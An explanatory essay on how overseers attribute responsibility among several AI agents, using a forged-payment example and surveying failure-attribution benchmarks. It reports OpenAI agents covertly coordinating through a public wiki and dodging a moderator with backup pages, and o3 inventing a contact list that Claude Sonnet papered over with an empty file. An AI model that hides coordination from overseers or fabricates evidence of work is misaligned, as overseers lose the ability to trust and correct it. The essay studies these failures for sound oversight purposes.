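# Shared responsibility among AI agents: who answers for a contested joint action

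## Several agents, one contested action

Shared responsibility among AI agents is the problem of deciding which of several agents answer for something they brought about together, and to what extent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by acting, which can include sending messages or instructions to other agents. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An overseer reviews what agents did and can correct, stop or sanction them. An action is contested when somebody disputes it or its outcome, and the overseer then has to say who answers for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this attribution in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They regard it as plain record keeping when only one agent acted. With several agents, attribution can be hard even when the overseer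 knows every fact.

Take a company that pays its suppliers through five agents. A forged invoice for 100,000 comes in, and a planner drafts the payment. Two reviewers, A and B, both approve the draft, although the company's rules ask for only one approval. A sender then sends the money. A fifth agent, the monitor, could halt the payment and does not. The loss occurs exactly when these conditions hold together:

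loss = (planner drafts) and (A approves or B approves) and (sender sends) and (monitor does not halt)

The agents differ in how well they did their jobs. Reviewer A had a duty to check the bank details, which would have exposed the forgery, but approved the payment without checking them. Reviewer B was assigned a different check and did it correctly. The monitor should have stopped the payment because it met the monitor's rule for halting. The planner and the sender followed their instructions.

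The sender in the payment case had two approvals and did what its instructions required. An overseer in a hurry might still blame it because it acted last, and logs tend to support that conclusion. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third-party tool and gets back sensitive data. The audit log records the second agent's call but not the delegation that led to it.

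Blaming the first agent to err means blaming reviewer A instead, because the planner acted earlier but broke no rule. This fits the ordinary sense of who did wrong. But if A had done the check and refused, B's approval would still have let the payment through. This approach also overlooks the monitor, which neglected a duty and could have prevented the loss on its own.

The overseer could hold all five agents responsible, but that would treat B, which did its check properly, the same as A, which did not. Or the overseer could hold none of them responsible, because each has an excuse. The planner and sender followed instructions, B did its check, A's approval was unnecessary, and the monitor was only a backup for a payment that two reviewers had approved. Some of these excuses are much better than others, but they show how five agents can lose 100,000 and leave the overseer unable to identify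 anyone as responsible.

### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than AI, and Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named it the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual replies, assigning responsibility by rank and assigning it to the whole body, because he thought both distort the notion of responsibility. He argued that responsibility should stay personal and depend on whether an official's conduct caused the outcome and whether the official acted knowingly and without compulsion.

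Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the argument to companies and agencies and argued against both the answer that everyone is responsible and the answer that no one is. If only the organisation answers, then all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. The "no one" answer often rests on what Thompson calls the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Reviewer A's defence has this form, since B approved too. But B could say the same about A, so accepting the excuse would clear both reviewers and leave nobody to answer for the approval.

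Responsibility for computer failures was hard to assign long before AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person, because each person's negligence might not have been fatal on its own.

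Everyone involved in that case was human. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that AI agents make responsibility harder to assign, because a human organisation has a chain of command that settles who is ultimately responsible. An agent that coordinates others has nominal authority but sees little of their reasoning, while the agent that performs the action lacks the wider context. This argument rests on how such systems are built, and some companies could give their agents a stricter hierarchy. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) connects the problem of many hands among interacting agents with the "responsibility gap", a phrase that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines whose behaviour the manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. Among several agents, a responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no individual agent is responsible under the definition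 in use, so whether the forged payment leaves one depends on that definition.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. They call this last case diffuse causation and hold that only the participating agents together can then answer for the outcome. In the case of the forged payment, the overseer already knows what each agent did but has no rule for reaching a verdict from those facts, so better logs would not help.

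### What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the word has several meanings. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: having the duties of a role, causing something, having to pay or be punished under the law, and having the mental capacity to be responsible. Four terms are enough for the payment case. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Fault is the breach of a duty that applied to the agent. Accountability means being required to explain an outcome and to bear consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and only people and organisations bear it.

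Accountability is the most loosely used of these terms. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Bovens gives a widely used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*: an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, the overseer can call all five agents to account without presuming that any of them did wrong. The sender may give a full explanation and face no consequences. Reviewer A would have to explain why it skipped a check.

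The most common test of causal responsibility is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of torts (civil wrongs). By this test, the planner's draft and the sender's transfer were each causes of the company's loss, but A's approval was not, because the company would have lost the money even without it.

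The two approvals are a case of overdetermination because each was enough for the payment to go out without the other, given what the planner, sender and monitor did. Under the but-for test, neither A's approval nor B's counts as a cause, yet the payment could not have gone out if neither had approved. Courts reject that result when two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm, and hold both liable, but B did nothing culpable.

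Preemption looks similar. One action brings about the outcome before another, which would have done so, can take effect. The example contains no preemption, but it would if the system released the money at the first approval and A's arrived before B had finished. A's approval would then have caused the release, and B's would have come too late. In such cases, the law usually holds the first actor liable but not the second.

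The monitor's part is an omission, since it failed to issue a required halt. Omissions are hard to treat as causes because so many parties fail to do the same thing. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss Helen Beebee's puzzle about a man who promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, yet nobody counts her among the causes of its death. Similarly, countless other programs failed to halt the forged payment, but the monitor stands out because it had the means to halt it and a rule required it to.

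Once the overseer separates fault from but-for causation, the five agents fill every combination of the two:

| Agent | What it did | Breached a duty? | But-for cause of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Drafted the payment as instructed | No | Yes |
| Reviewer A | Approved without the required check | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Approved after doing its own check correctly | No | No |
| Sender | Sent the payment as instructed | No | Yes |
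| Monitor | Did not halt, though its rule required it | Yes | Yes |

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, summarised in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, sets three conditions: the act must have caused the harm, it must have been faulty in making harm inappropriately likely, and the harm must be of the sort that the fault made likely. The monitor satisfies all three. Reviewer A satisfies the last two, since a check of bank details is meant to prevent the payment of forged invoices, so the only dispute is whether A's act caused the harm. More refined tests of causation answer that question differently from the but-for test.

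None of this requires AI agents to be moral agents, beings that can deserve praise or blame. For Braham and van Hees, moral responsibility requires an appropriately autonomous choice, a causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that current computers qualify. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed extending the term "moral agent" to artificial agents, but holding them accountable rather than responsible. They compared such agents to dogs, which people correct or punish without thinking them morally responsible; an artificial agent that behaves badly can be modified or deleted. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the machines. Her objection is strong when somebody must make amends, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which of five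 agents to change. For that decision, "A is responsible" can simply mean that A breached a duty, or contributed to the loss, in a way that calls for correction.

### What a verdict is for

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives justice and compensation for victims, and better policy, as reasons to establish where responsibility lies. Cranefield and Oren adopt a more detailed list of remedies from work on public services: redress (correcting the error), sanctions, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. For AI agents, this guarantee often means retraining or reconfiguring them. Each remedy calls for a different answer in the case of the forged payment.

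The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes a forward-looking responsibility to remedy harm, and raises the possibility that it falls to whoever is most able to do so, whether or not they caused the harm. If the bank allows the company to recall the transfer, the sender may be the right agent to request the recall, even if it did nothing wrong.

Retraining is meant to prevent a repeat. Suppose the company corrects only reviewer A, and the same forgery arrives again. A now refuses, but B approves as before, and the payment goes through. Correcting only the monitor would stop the payment. Requiring two approvals would not help while A keeps skipping its check, but it would work once A is reliable. So if the company blames and corrects only A, whose fault is the easiest to see, it remains exposed to the same fraud. The correction also has to reach every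 copy, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, operators can start many instances from one specification, and a single flaw then recurs in all of them.

Sometimes people can prevent a repeat of a failure even when no one was at fault. Cranefield and Oren invent an earthquake relief mission in which a supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an unmapped obstacle and delivers hours late, while wounded people get worse. The operator asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial survey. Its rule allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed its rule, so the operator changes the rule. The operator also postpones drone maintenance to fit in more mapping flights, and several drones stop working a few days later. Thompson allows for this sort of failure by advising organisations to separate structural defects from individual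 errors, then appoint particular people to watch over the structure, who will be to blame if they neglect it.

Sanctions ordinarily presuppose fault, so the only candidates are A and the monitor. The effect of a sanction on an AI agent is less clear. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to devote more resources to goals for which it is accountable, to avoid penalties. Reid and colleagues hold that agents built on large language models have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. A designer could perhaps build an agent that weighs penalties, but an overseer has no reason to assume that A does. Withdrawing A's power to approve payments restricts what A can do, whether or not the threat of losing that power would have changed its behaviour.

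Compensation differs again because the payments, which will come from people or organisations, must add up to whatever the company recovers of its 100,000. Blame need not add up to a fixed sum, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* holds that there is never a finite amount of responsibility to distribute. It cites Michael Zimmerman's example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they divided a fixed quantity of responsibility, each could reduce his own part by recruiting more helpers, so Zimmerman holds each of them fully responsible. An overseer can likewise find A and the monitor each fully at fault and still have to tell the company who pays what.

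Helen Nissenbaum, writing about software in the 1990s, recommended keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate, because compensation centres on the victim while accountability covers the conduct of everyone involved. In the payment case, an insurer might cover the whole loss within a week, but the monitor would still let through payments that its rule requires it to halt.

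## What oversight of a single agent leaves out

To oversee a single agent, the overseer compares the principal's instructions with the log of what the agent did, and stops or changes the agent if the two don't match. This procedure assumes one set of instructions, one agent behind the action, one log and one place to intervene. In the payment case, the company has five sets of instructions, five logs and five agents it could correct, and no agent could have lost the money on its own.

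*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a person can't approve every action of a busy agent without losing the benefit of delegating, while a review of overall results comes too late to prevent some harms. It proposes that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

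One example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision. Even a single agent can therefore do harm without taking any action that looks wrong by itself. The leader can still find the pattern in one log and correct it by changing that agent's agenda. If five agents had shared the work, each might have turned away one student, and no single log would have shown the pattern.

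Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must answer for harms her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. The company that supplied the agent may also be fully answerable. But they limit this analysis to a single principal, and say it "resists straightforward extension" to agents that negotiate jointly, to several people who share oversight, and to principals that are institutions. The difficulty seems to be that the agenda's authority comes from the roles of one particular person. The payment case falls outside the analysis because its principal is a company. Baum and colleagues suggest distributed agendas and layered inspection as ways to extend the account, but don't develop either.

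### How every agent can pass its own review

Checking a single agent's mandate establishes whether its action fell within the permissions its principal granted. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents can instruct or create other agents, the overseer must also check whether each one passed on only the authority it had. In the "confused deputy" problem, for example, an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action.

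Checking each agent's permissions would not have prevented the company from losing 100,000. The planner was allowed to draft payments, both reviewers were allowed to approve them, and the sender was allowed to send approved ones. The monitor took no action, so the check would have had nothing to examine in its case.

A review of duties is stricter and would catch reviewer A and the monitor. But it would find no fault if the company had told A to check the invoice's arithmetic, B to check the budget, and the monitor to halt only payments that nobody had approved. All five agents would then have done their jobs correctly, and the company would still have lost the money because none of them checked the bank details. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes failures of this type.

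Sometimes the fault is in the message between the agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but it doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose a form with required fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks when one is empty. An overseer who reviewed the two agents separately could easily miss this fix, because it is a change to the message format.

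Agents run by OpenAI provided a much larger case in May and June 2026. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues. The agents were apparently working on a timed web research test and used public wikis to leave each other answers. On 24 May they began posting links to DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German developers. A moderator cleaned up the spam on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the apparent coordination went undetected until late August.

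One agent adding a link to a wiki is a minor nuisance, and a reviewer who saw only that edit would have had little reason to worry. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that other agents, probably operated by OpenAI, wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but this did not appear to lead to coordination. Public notes were therefore part of a joint operation in one case but apparently not in the other. An overseer has to look at what other agents did with the notes to tell the two cases apart.

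Even when one agent clearly started a problem, correcting that agent may leave the rest of the problem in place. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that the list was missing, and the agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

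The operators eventually banned o3, the obvious agent to remove, after it had spread false information for months. The ban didn't change how Sonnet responded to a missing file or how readily the other agents treated a file's existence as evidence, so a made-up claim from another agent could have set off the same search.

The sender is the most visible actor in the payment case. If the company replaces it with a new agent under the same instructions, that agent will receive the same draft with the same two approvals, and pay. The company could instead tell the sender to check bank details itself, which would stop the forgery because the sender was a but-for cause of the loss. But A would still approve payments without checking them, the monitor would still fail to halt them, and the company would depend entirely on the sender's new check.

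### Five logs and five accounts

The overseer must then find out what happened. The sender's log shows two approvals but no sign that A skipped its check. A's own log may not show this either, because a skipped check leaves no entry unless the system records missing steps. Reid and colleagues note that people may be able to read each agent's log and still struggle to understand the whole, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread across several agents and the messages between them.

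Sorting the logs by time does not fully solve this. Foster compares the task to tracing faults in distributed computer systems, where events form a partial order, in which some events influence later ones and others happen independently. If A approved a minute after B, the overseer still needs to know whether A had seen B's approval and may have relied on it, or whether the two decided separately.

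The overseer could also ask the agents to explain their actions. Cranefield and Oren set out what an agent would need in order to answer. As it works, it has to record the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the results it observed. When the overseer asks for an account, the agent has to select from this record, because a person could rarely absorb all of it. It also needs a protocol for the discussion that follows, in which the overseer can ask why it did something and what it would have done if the facts had been different.

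One agent's account is often not enough. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake scenario, the supply robot explains its detour by saying that the rescue robot was in the way, so the operator has to ask the rescue robot what it was doing there. Reviewer A could explain why it skipped the check, but it may not know whether the payment would have gone through without its approval, because that depends on B and the monitor. Cranefield and Oren don't try to settle which agents are responsible, a problem they regard as well studied elsewhere. Their process starts once somebody has decided whom to question.

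The agents' own accounts may also be unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that when agents made decisions in pairs, their judgements of responsibility had little connection with how they compromised. The paper warns against relying on such reports for oversight. An agent can also be wrong about which messages were its own. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent read its earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting source code to compare with the supposed copy. An overseer should therefore check A's explanation against the logs, including those of the agents A dealt with.

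### Treating the whole system as one agent

A natural reply is that the overseer should treat the five agents as one instead of trying to identify which of them were responsible. The company set them up as a single system to pay suppliers, and that system paid a forger. This reply assumes only that the overseer can supervise the group like a single agent, not that the group is one in any deeper sense.

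Reid and colleagues argue that failures involving several agents can't be reduced to failures of individual agents, and that companies should test the assembled system as well as its parts. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, want designers to aim for agreement across the whole system as well as each agent's alignment with human values. They point out that common measures of individual agents, such as filters for toxic language, miss cases in which each agent does what is best locally but the group does worse. The order in which two agents propose plans can also change the outcome, even when the starting conditions are identical.

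Reid and colleagues' position paper draws most of its evidence from other studies. Its case for looking at the whole system is convincing, but agreement among agents is a doubtful safeguard. Both reviewers agreed that the company should pay the forged invoice. *Agents of Chaos* describes two agents that checked with each other whether to trust someone, but both relied on a Discord account that the attacker claimed to have compromised, so their agreement only reinforced the mistake. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

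Treating the system as one agent works best when the overseer needs to stop it. The company can shut down or replace all its payment agents without knowing which of them was at fault. The shutdown has to reach every agent, since agents launched by a supervising agent may keep running after the supervising agent stops. Activity on the German wiki fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but there was a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. If all the agents are copies of one flawed model, correcting that model may be the right response.

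Correcting a system whose parts do different jobs is harder. A defender of the reply could say that the company still doesn't need to know who was responsible, because it can change some of the agents, submit the forged invoice again and keep whatever works. If changing an agent makes it refuse or halt this payment, 29 of the 31 ways to change one or more of the five agents prevent the loss. Only changing A alone or B alone fails.

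So the test rules out very little. Having the planner check bank details passes just as repairing the monitor does, while correcting A alone fails, although A plainly needs correcting. Tests on other invoices would rule out some of the 29 changes, such as those that block genuine payments. To choose sensibly among the rest, the company has to look at what each agent was supposed to do and what it did. Hu and colleagues accept something similar, since they also call for tracking where information and decisions came from.

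The reply has a more serious problem when the agents have different owners. Suppose an outside auditing firm runs reviewer A and a bank runs the monitor. The company can stop its own planner and sender, but it can't retrain the other two agents or read their full logs. Reid and colleagues explain that each organisation's records stay within that organisation unless they have all agreed on common identities for their agents, a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, and signed records of what each agent did. No single organisation can test the complete system, either.

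Different owners may also want different things. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety. Putting one agent in charge may help, but the paper notes that this is not always possible in systems that nobody designed. The wiki's moderator had no such authority over OpenAI's agents and could only delete their pages while they made more copies.

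## Naming one responsible agent from a log

An overseer who can't correct a whole system at once has to choose which agents to correct, and the simplest approach is to choose one. Engineers face the same task when a team of agents fails and they want to know what to repair. They use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step that made a run fail from its log. Much of the research on automating this task relies on Who&When, which appeared in May 2025 and supplied a definition of the responsible agent and a set of test cases.

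### The decisive error

In Who&When, the decisive error is the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The agent that took this action is the responsible agent. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition out for logs in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Correct the action at step i, let the later agents respond to the corrected version, and see whether the run now succeeds:

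decisive step = the smallest i for which correcting step i alone makes the run succeed

responsible agent = the agent that acted at the decisive step

This is the but-for test with two restrictions. First, the step must be an error, as Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *DeFA*. A planner that correctly followed its instructions is therefore not a candidate, even if the loss depended on its draft. Second, if correcting any one of several errors would have been enough, only the earliest counts. Liao and colleagues accept that a run may contain several such errors, and choose the earliest, following Who&When.

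Deng and colleagues give an example in which the definition works well. A team of agents has to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. One agent fetches a table of rankings at step 12, another compares the rankings at step 16, and the team answers five at step 19, but the correct answer is six. The table is right, but the second agent leaves out the film in tenth place and includes the one just below it. Step 19 only repeats the mistake, so the decisive error is at step 16.

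### Scores on the Who&When test

The test consists of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and average 51.6 steps. Experts reviewed each log over several rounds until they agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The first experiments compared three ways of asking a language model to name the responsible agent and the step where the error occurred. The model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop when it found the error, or use binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error until one step remained. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

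The step score was no better than guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated how often a program could name the right step without reading the logs. It would be right for 15.9% of the shorter runs by always naming the first step, and for 12% of the Magentic-One runs by always naming the last.

Scores have risen a good deal since then, mostly because of methods that trace how an error passes from one step to the next. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) had a language model list suspicious steps, draw a graph of which steps depended on which, and pick a suspect. A second model then estimated how much closer the final answer would come to the right one if the steps around the suspect were correct. With DeepSeek-R1, this method found the decisive step in 53.2% of the shorter runs and 22.4% of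 the Magentic-One runs. The method requires the right answer to the task.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small neural network on other failed runs to estimate how likely each agent and each step was to be at fault. The network alone found the decisive step in only 20.1% of the Who&When runs. But adding its estimates to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, raised that model's step score from 22.3% to 43.5%. ASCon's better-known scores of 81% for the agent and 63% for the step come from TracerTraj, a different test that resembles the network's training data.

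DeFA, from October 2026, appears to have the highest published scores for all 184 runs, at 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. It maps which steps used instructions or results from earlier ones. It then looks for steps that may have violated the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what later agents did with it, and chooses one of these steps. The step score fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues hid the traces from the model making the final choice but gave it the same candidate steps and evidence.

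| Method | Language model | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| Step by step | GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% | Deng and colleagues |
| Binary search | GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% | Deng and colleagues |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 43.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| ASCon's estimates added to the prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.4% | 43.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
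| Tracing of errors and of unproductive loops | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% | Liao and colleagues |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |

The figures for DCFA and for Liao and colleagues' method combine their separate results for the two kinds of run. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but found far more decisive steps than GLM-5.2 did with the three original ways of asking. The method therefore seems to matter more than the model's age.

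The newest method, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026), starts from the final result and selects the earlier steps connected to it, either because one agent handed work to another or because the same content reappears. The model then chooses among these steps in a single call. In the paper's main experiments, CoLFA found more decisive steps than ten other methods, including DCFA, and used 66–90% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the most accurate of the ten. DeFA was not among them, so it's unclear whether CoLFA or DeFA is more accurate.

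With DeFA, an overseer would still name the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the runs. In about a fifth, the overseer would name the right agent for the wrong action, and might then retrain that agent to change behaviour that was fine. DeFA does much worse on long logs, finding the decisive step only 17.2% of the time in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

### Labels made by reading and labels made by replay

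All these scores measure agreement with the experts. The definition depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the experts judged this by inspecting the logs. A more direct method is counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded episode with one action changed to see whether the outcome changes.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to study 596 failures of a single agent that served simulated airline and shop customers. They looked for a decisive action, meaning the first one after which the agent could no longer complete the customer's request. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) contained one. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. These failures contain no wrong action to label, so by convention the label goes to the step where the agent gave up.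 The share of failures with a decisive action varies greatly between tasks and models, and reached 87.4% for another model on telecoms tasks. But where omissions are common, a test that requires a decisive step for every failure will contain many labels that replay cannot confirm.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original test, replays a successful run up to a chosen point, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail, so the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. This method produced 12,326 failures.

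The new test is easier. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of the 300 text-based runs that Deng and colleagues selected, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already identify nearly all the errors in them. Some of this success may come from surface cues rather than an understanding of the failures, since *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in the data and showed that they help to predict the labels. Each run also fails because of a single inserted error, so the test provides little evidence about failures that take two errors to cause.

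### When experts give different answers

The Who&When experts had to settle on one answer for each run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, March 2026) argues that this hid genuine disagreement, and introduces MP-Bench, a test that keeps every expert's answer. The test contains 289 logs, again from Magentic-One and from automatically assembled teams. Three experts independently reviewed every log. For each step, they decided whether it was "failure-inducing" and, if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done.

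The three experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

This 60% is a proportion of steps, and the experts could mark any number of steps in a log. A strict expert who marks every lapse will often disagree with a lenient one, even if both would hold the same agent most responsible. The figure therefore doesn't mean that experts would name different decisive errors in 60% of failures.

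To test language models, In and colleagues ranked the steps in each log by how many experts had marked them. They asked each model three times and ranked its answers in the same way. The score compares the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. A model scores higher when it lists steps that several experts marked and puts them near the top.

On logs from automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.78, while a random ranking scored 0.31. Scores were lower on the longer Magentic-One logs, at 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.37 for GPT-5.1 and 0.13 for a random ranking. Mixtures of models from different developers scored higher than any single model, reaching 0.82 on the first set of logs and 0.50 on the second.

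In and colleagues conclude that models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier tests accepted a single answer. Their results don't fully support this. The score of 0.79 comes from a metric that gives partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, so it isn't comparable with finding the exact step in 14.2% of runs. DeFA's later score of 52.7% on the original labels also suggests that much of the early weakness came from the methods.

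### Different standards and joint causes

Experts can disagree about a failure because they have different views of what the agents should have done. Two analysts in an example by In and colleagues look at the same log. One expects the agents to search the web first, while the other thinks they can start by writing code. They blame different steps, although they agree about everything that happened. The company could prevent such disagreements by writing down each agent's duties before the run.

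Written duties would not help if several agents contributed to the failure. In a case that Wang and colleagues analyse, three agents had to find the missing character in a program in an obscure language called Unlambda. One agent found only incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and the third agent made up a solution based on them. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting either of the first two steps would have helped, but not enough for the run to succeed.

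They extend the definition to cover such cases. When no single correction is enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. Here that error was the invented solution, so only the third agent counts as responsible, although Wang and colleagues say that the other two also contributed.

Failures with several errors seem to be common. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents' failures often contain several related errors, and maps how these depend on each other instead of looking for a single root. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81.1% of the 143 logs in the TRAIL test, and an average of about four per log. Some of those errors may have made no difference, because an agent can correct an earlier mistake. More directly, Audita's developers, whose system judges agents against declared duties, found that most of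 the failures they studied had joint causes.

If only one expert marked a step in MP-Bench, the other two may have had a different idea of the agent's job, or they may have noticed the same lapse and thought another agent's mistake was more important. MP-Bench can't show how often each explanation applies.

### The decisive error in the payment case

The company in the payment case has written down its agents' duties, so experts who accept its rules should agree that reviewer A and the monitor were at fault. Only one of them can be the responsible agent under the Who&When definition. Reviewer A made the first error, but B's approval would have let the payment through anyway, so A's approval is not the decisive error.

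The planner, reviewer B and the sender made no errors, which leaves the monitor. Halting the payment would have prevented the loss, so the monitor is the responsible agent if its failure to halt counts as a step. But many logs record only what agents do. If the monitor logged nothing, no step in the log meets the definition, and the failure has no responsible agent. Whether the overseer blames the monitor or nobody could therefore depend on a logging setting. In both cases A is not blamed, although it breached a duty.

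The answer also depends on the expert's standards. An expert who believes that agents should verify a supplier before drafting a payment would consider the planner's draft an error. Correcting it would have prevented the loss, and it came before all the other steps, so this expert would name the planner. The monitor's omission would be just as serious as before, but the expert would not name the monitor because the rule is to choose the earliest error.

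Now suppose that the company has no monitor and that B, like A, was supposed to check the bank details but didn't. Correcting only one reviewer's error would not stop the payment, because the other reviewer would still approve it. Neither approval is therefore a decisive error, even though the two reviewers together let the payment through.

Wang and colleagues' extension doesn't settle this case, since correcting either reviewer alone doesn't reduce the loss. The score that DCFA uses in practice does separate the reviewers, but only by the order of their approvals, which is a poor basis because they made the same mistake. DCFA corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the log and credits each step with the improvement it adds. If A approved first, correcting A adds nothing, and then correcting B as well prevents the loss, so the score singles out B. If B had approved first, it would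 single out A.

Who&When Pro could not reveal this weakness because it discards an inserted error if the run still succeeds. Its data therefore include no cases in which an agent skips a check but another safeguard makes the omission harmless.

### Why one name may be enough for debugging

An engineer debugging a system may not mind any of this, because the aim is only to find a change that works. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives a diagnosis credit if the change it recommends works when the run is replayed, whether or not that change addresses the earliest cause. By that standard, "the monitor" is a good answer in the payment case.

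Automated methods can also produce a single answer quickly. The MP-Bench experts each needed about 31 minutes for a Magentic-One log and 14 minutes for a shorter one. Wang and colleagues estimate that a language model that reads the whole log at once takes about 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens. DCFA takes about five minutes and 32,000 tokens, which is still less time than an expert needs.

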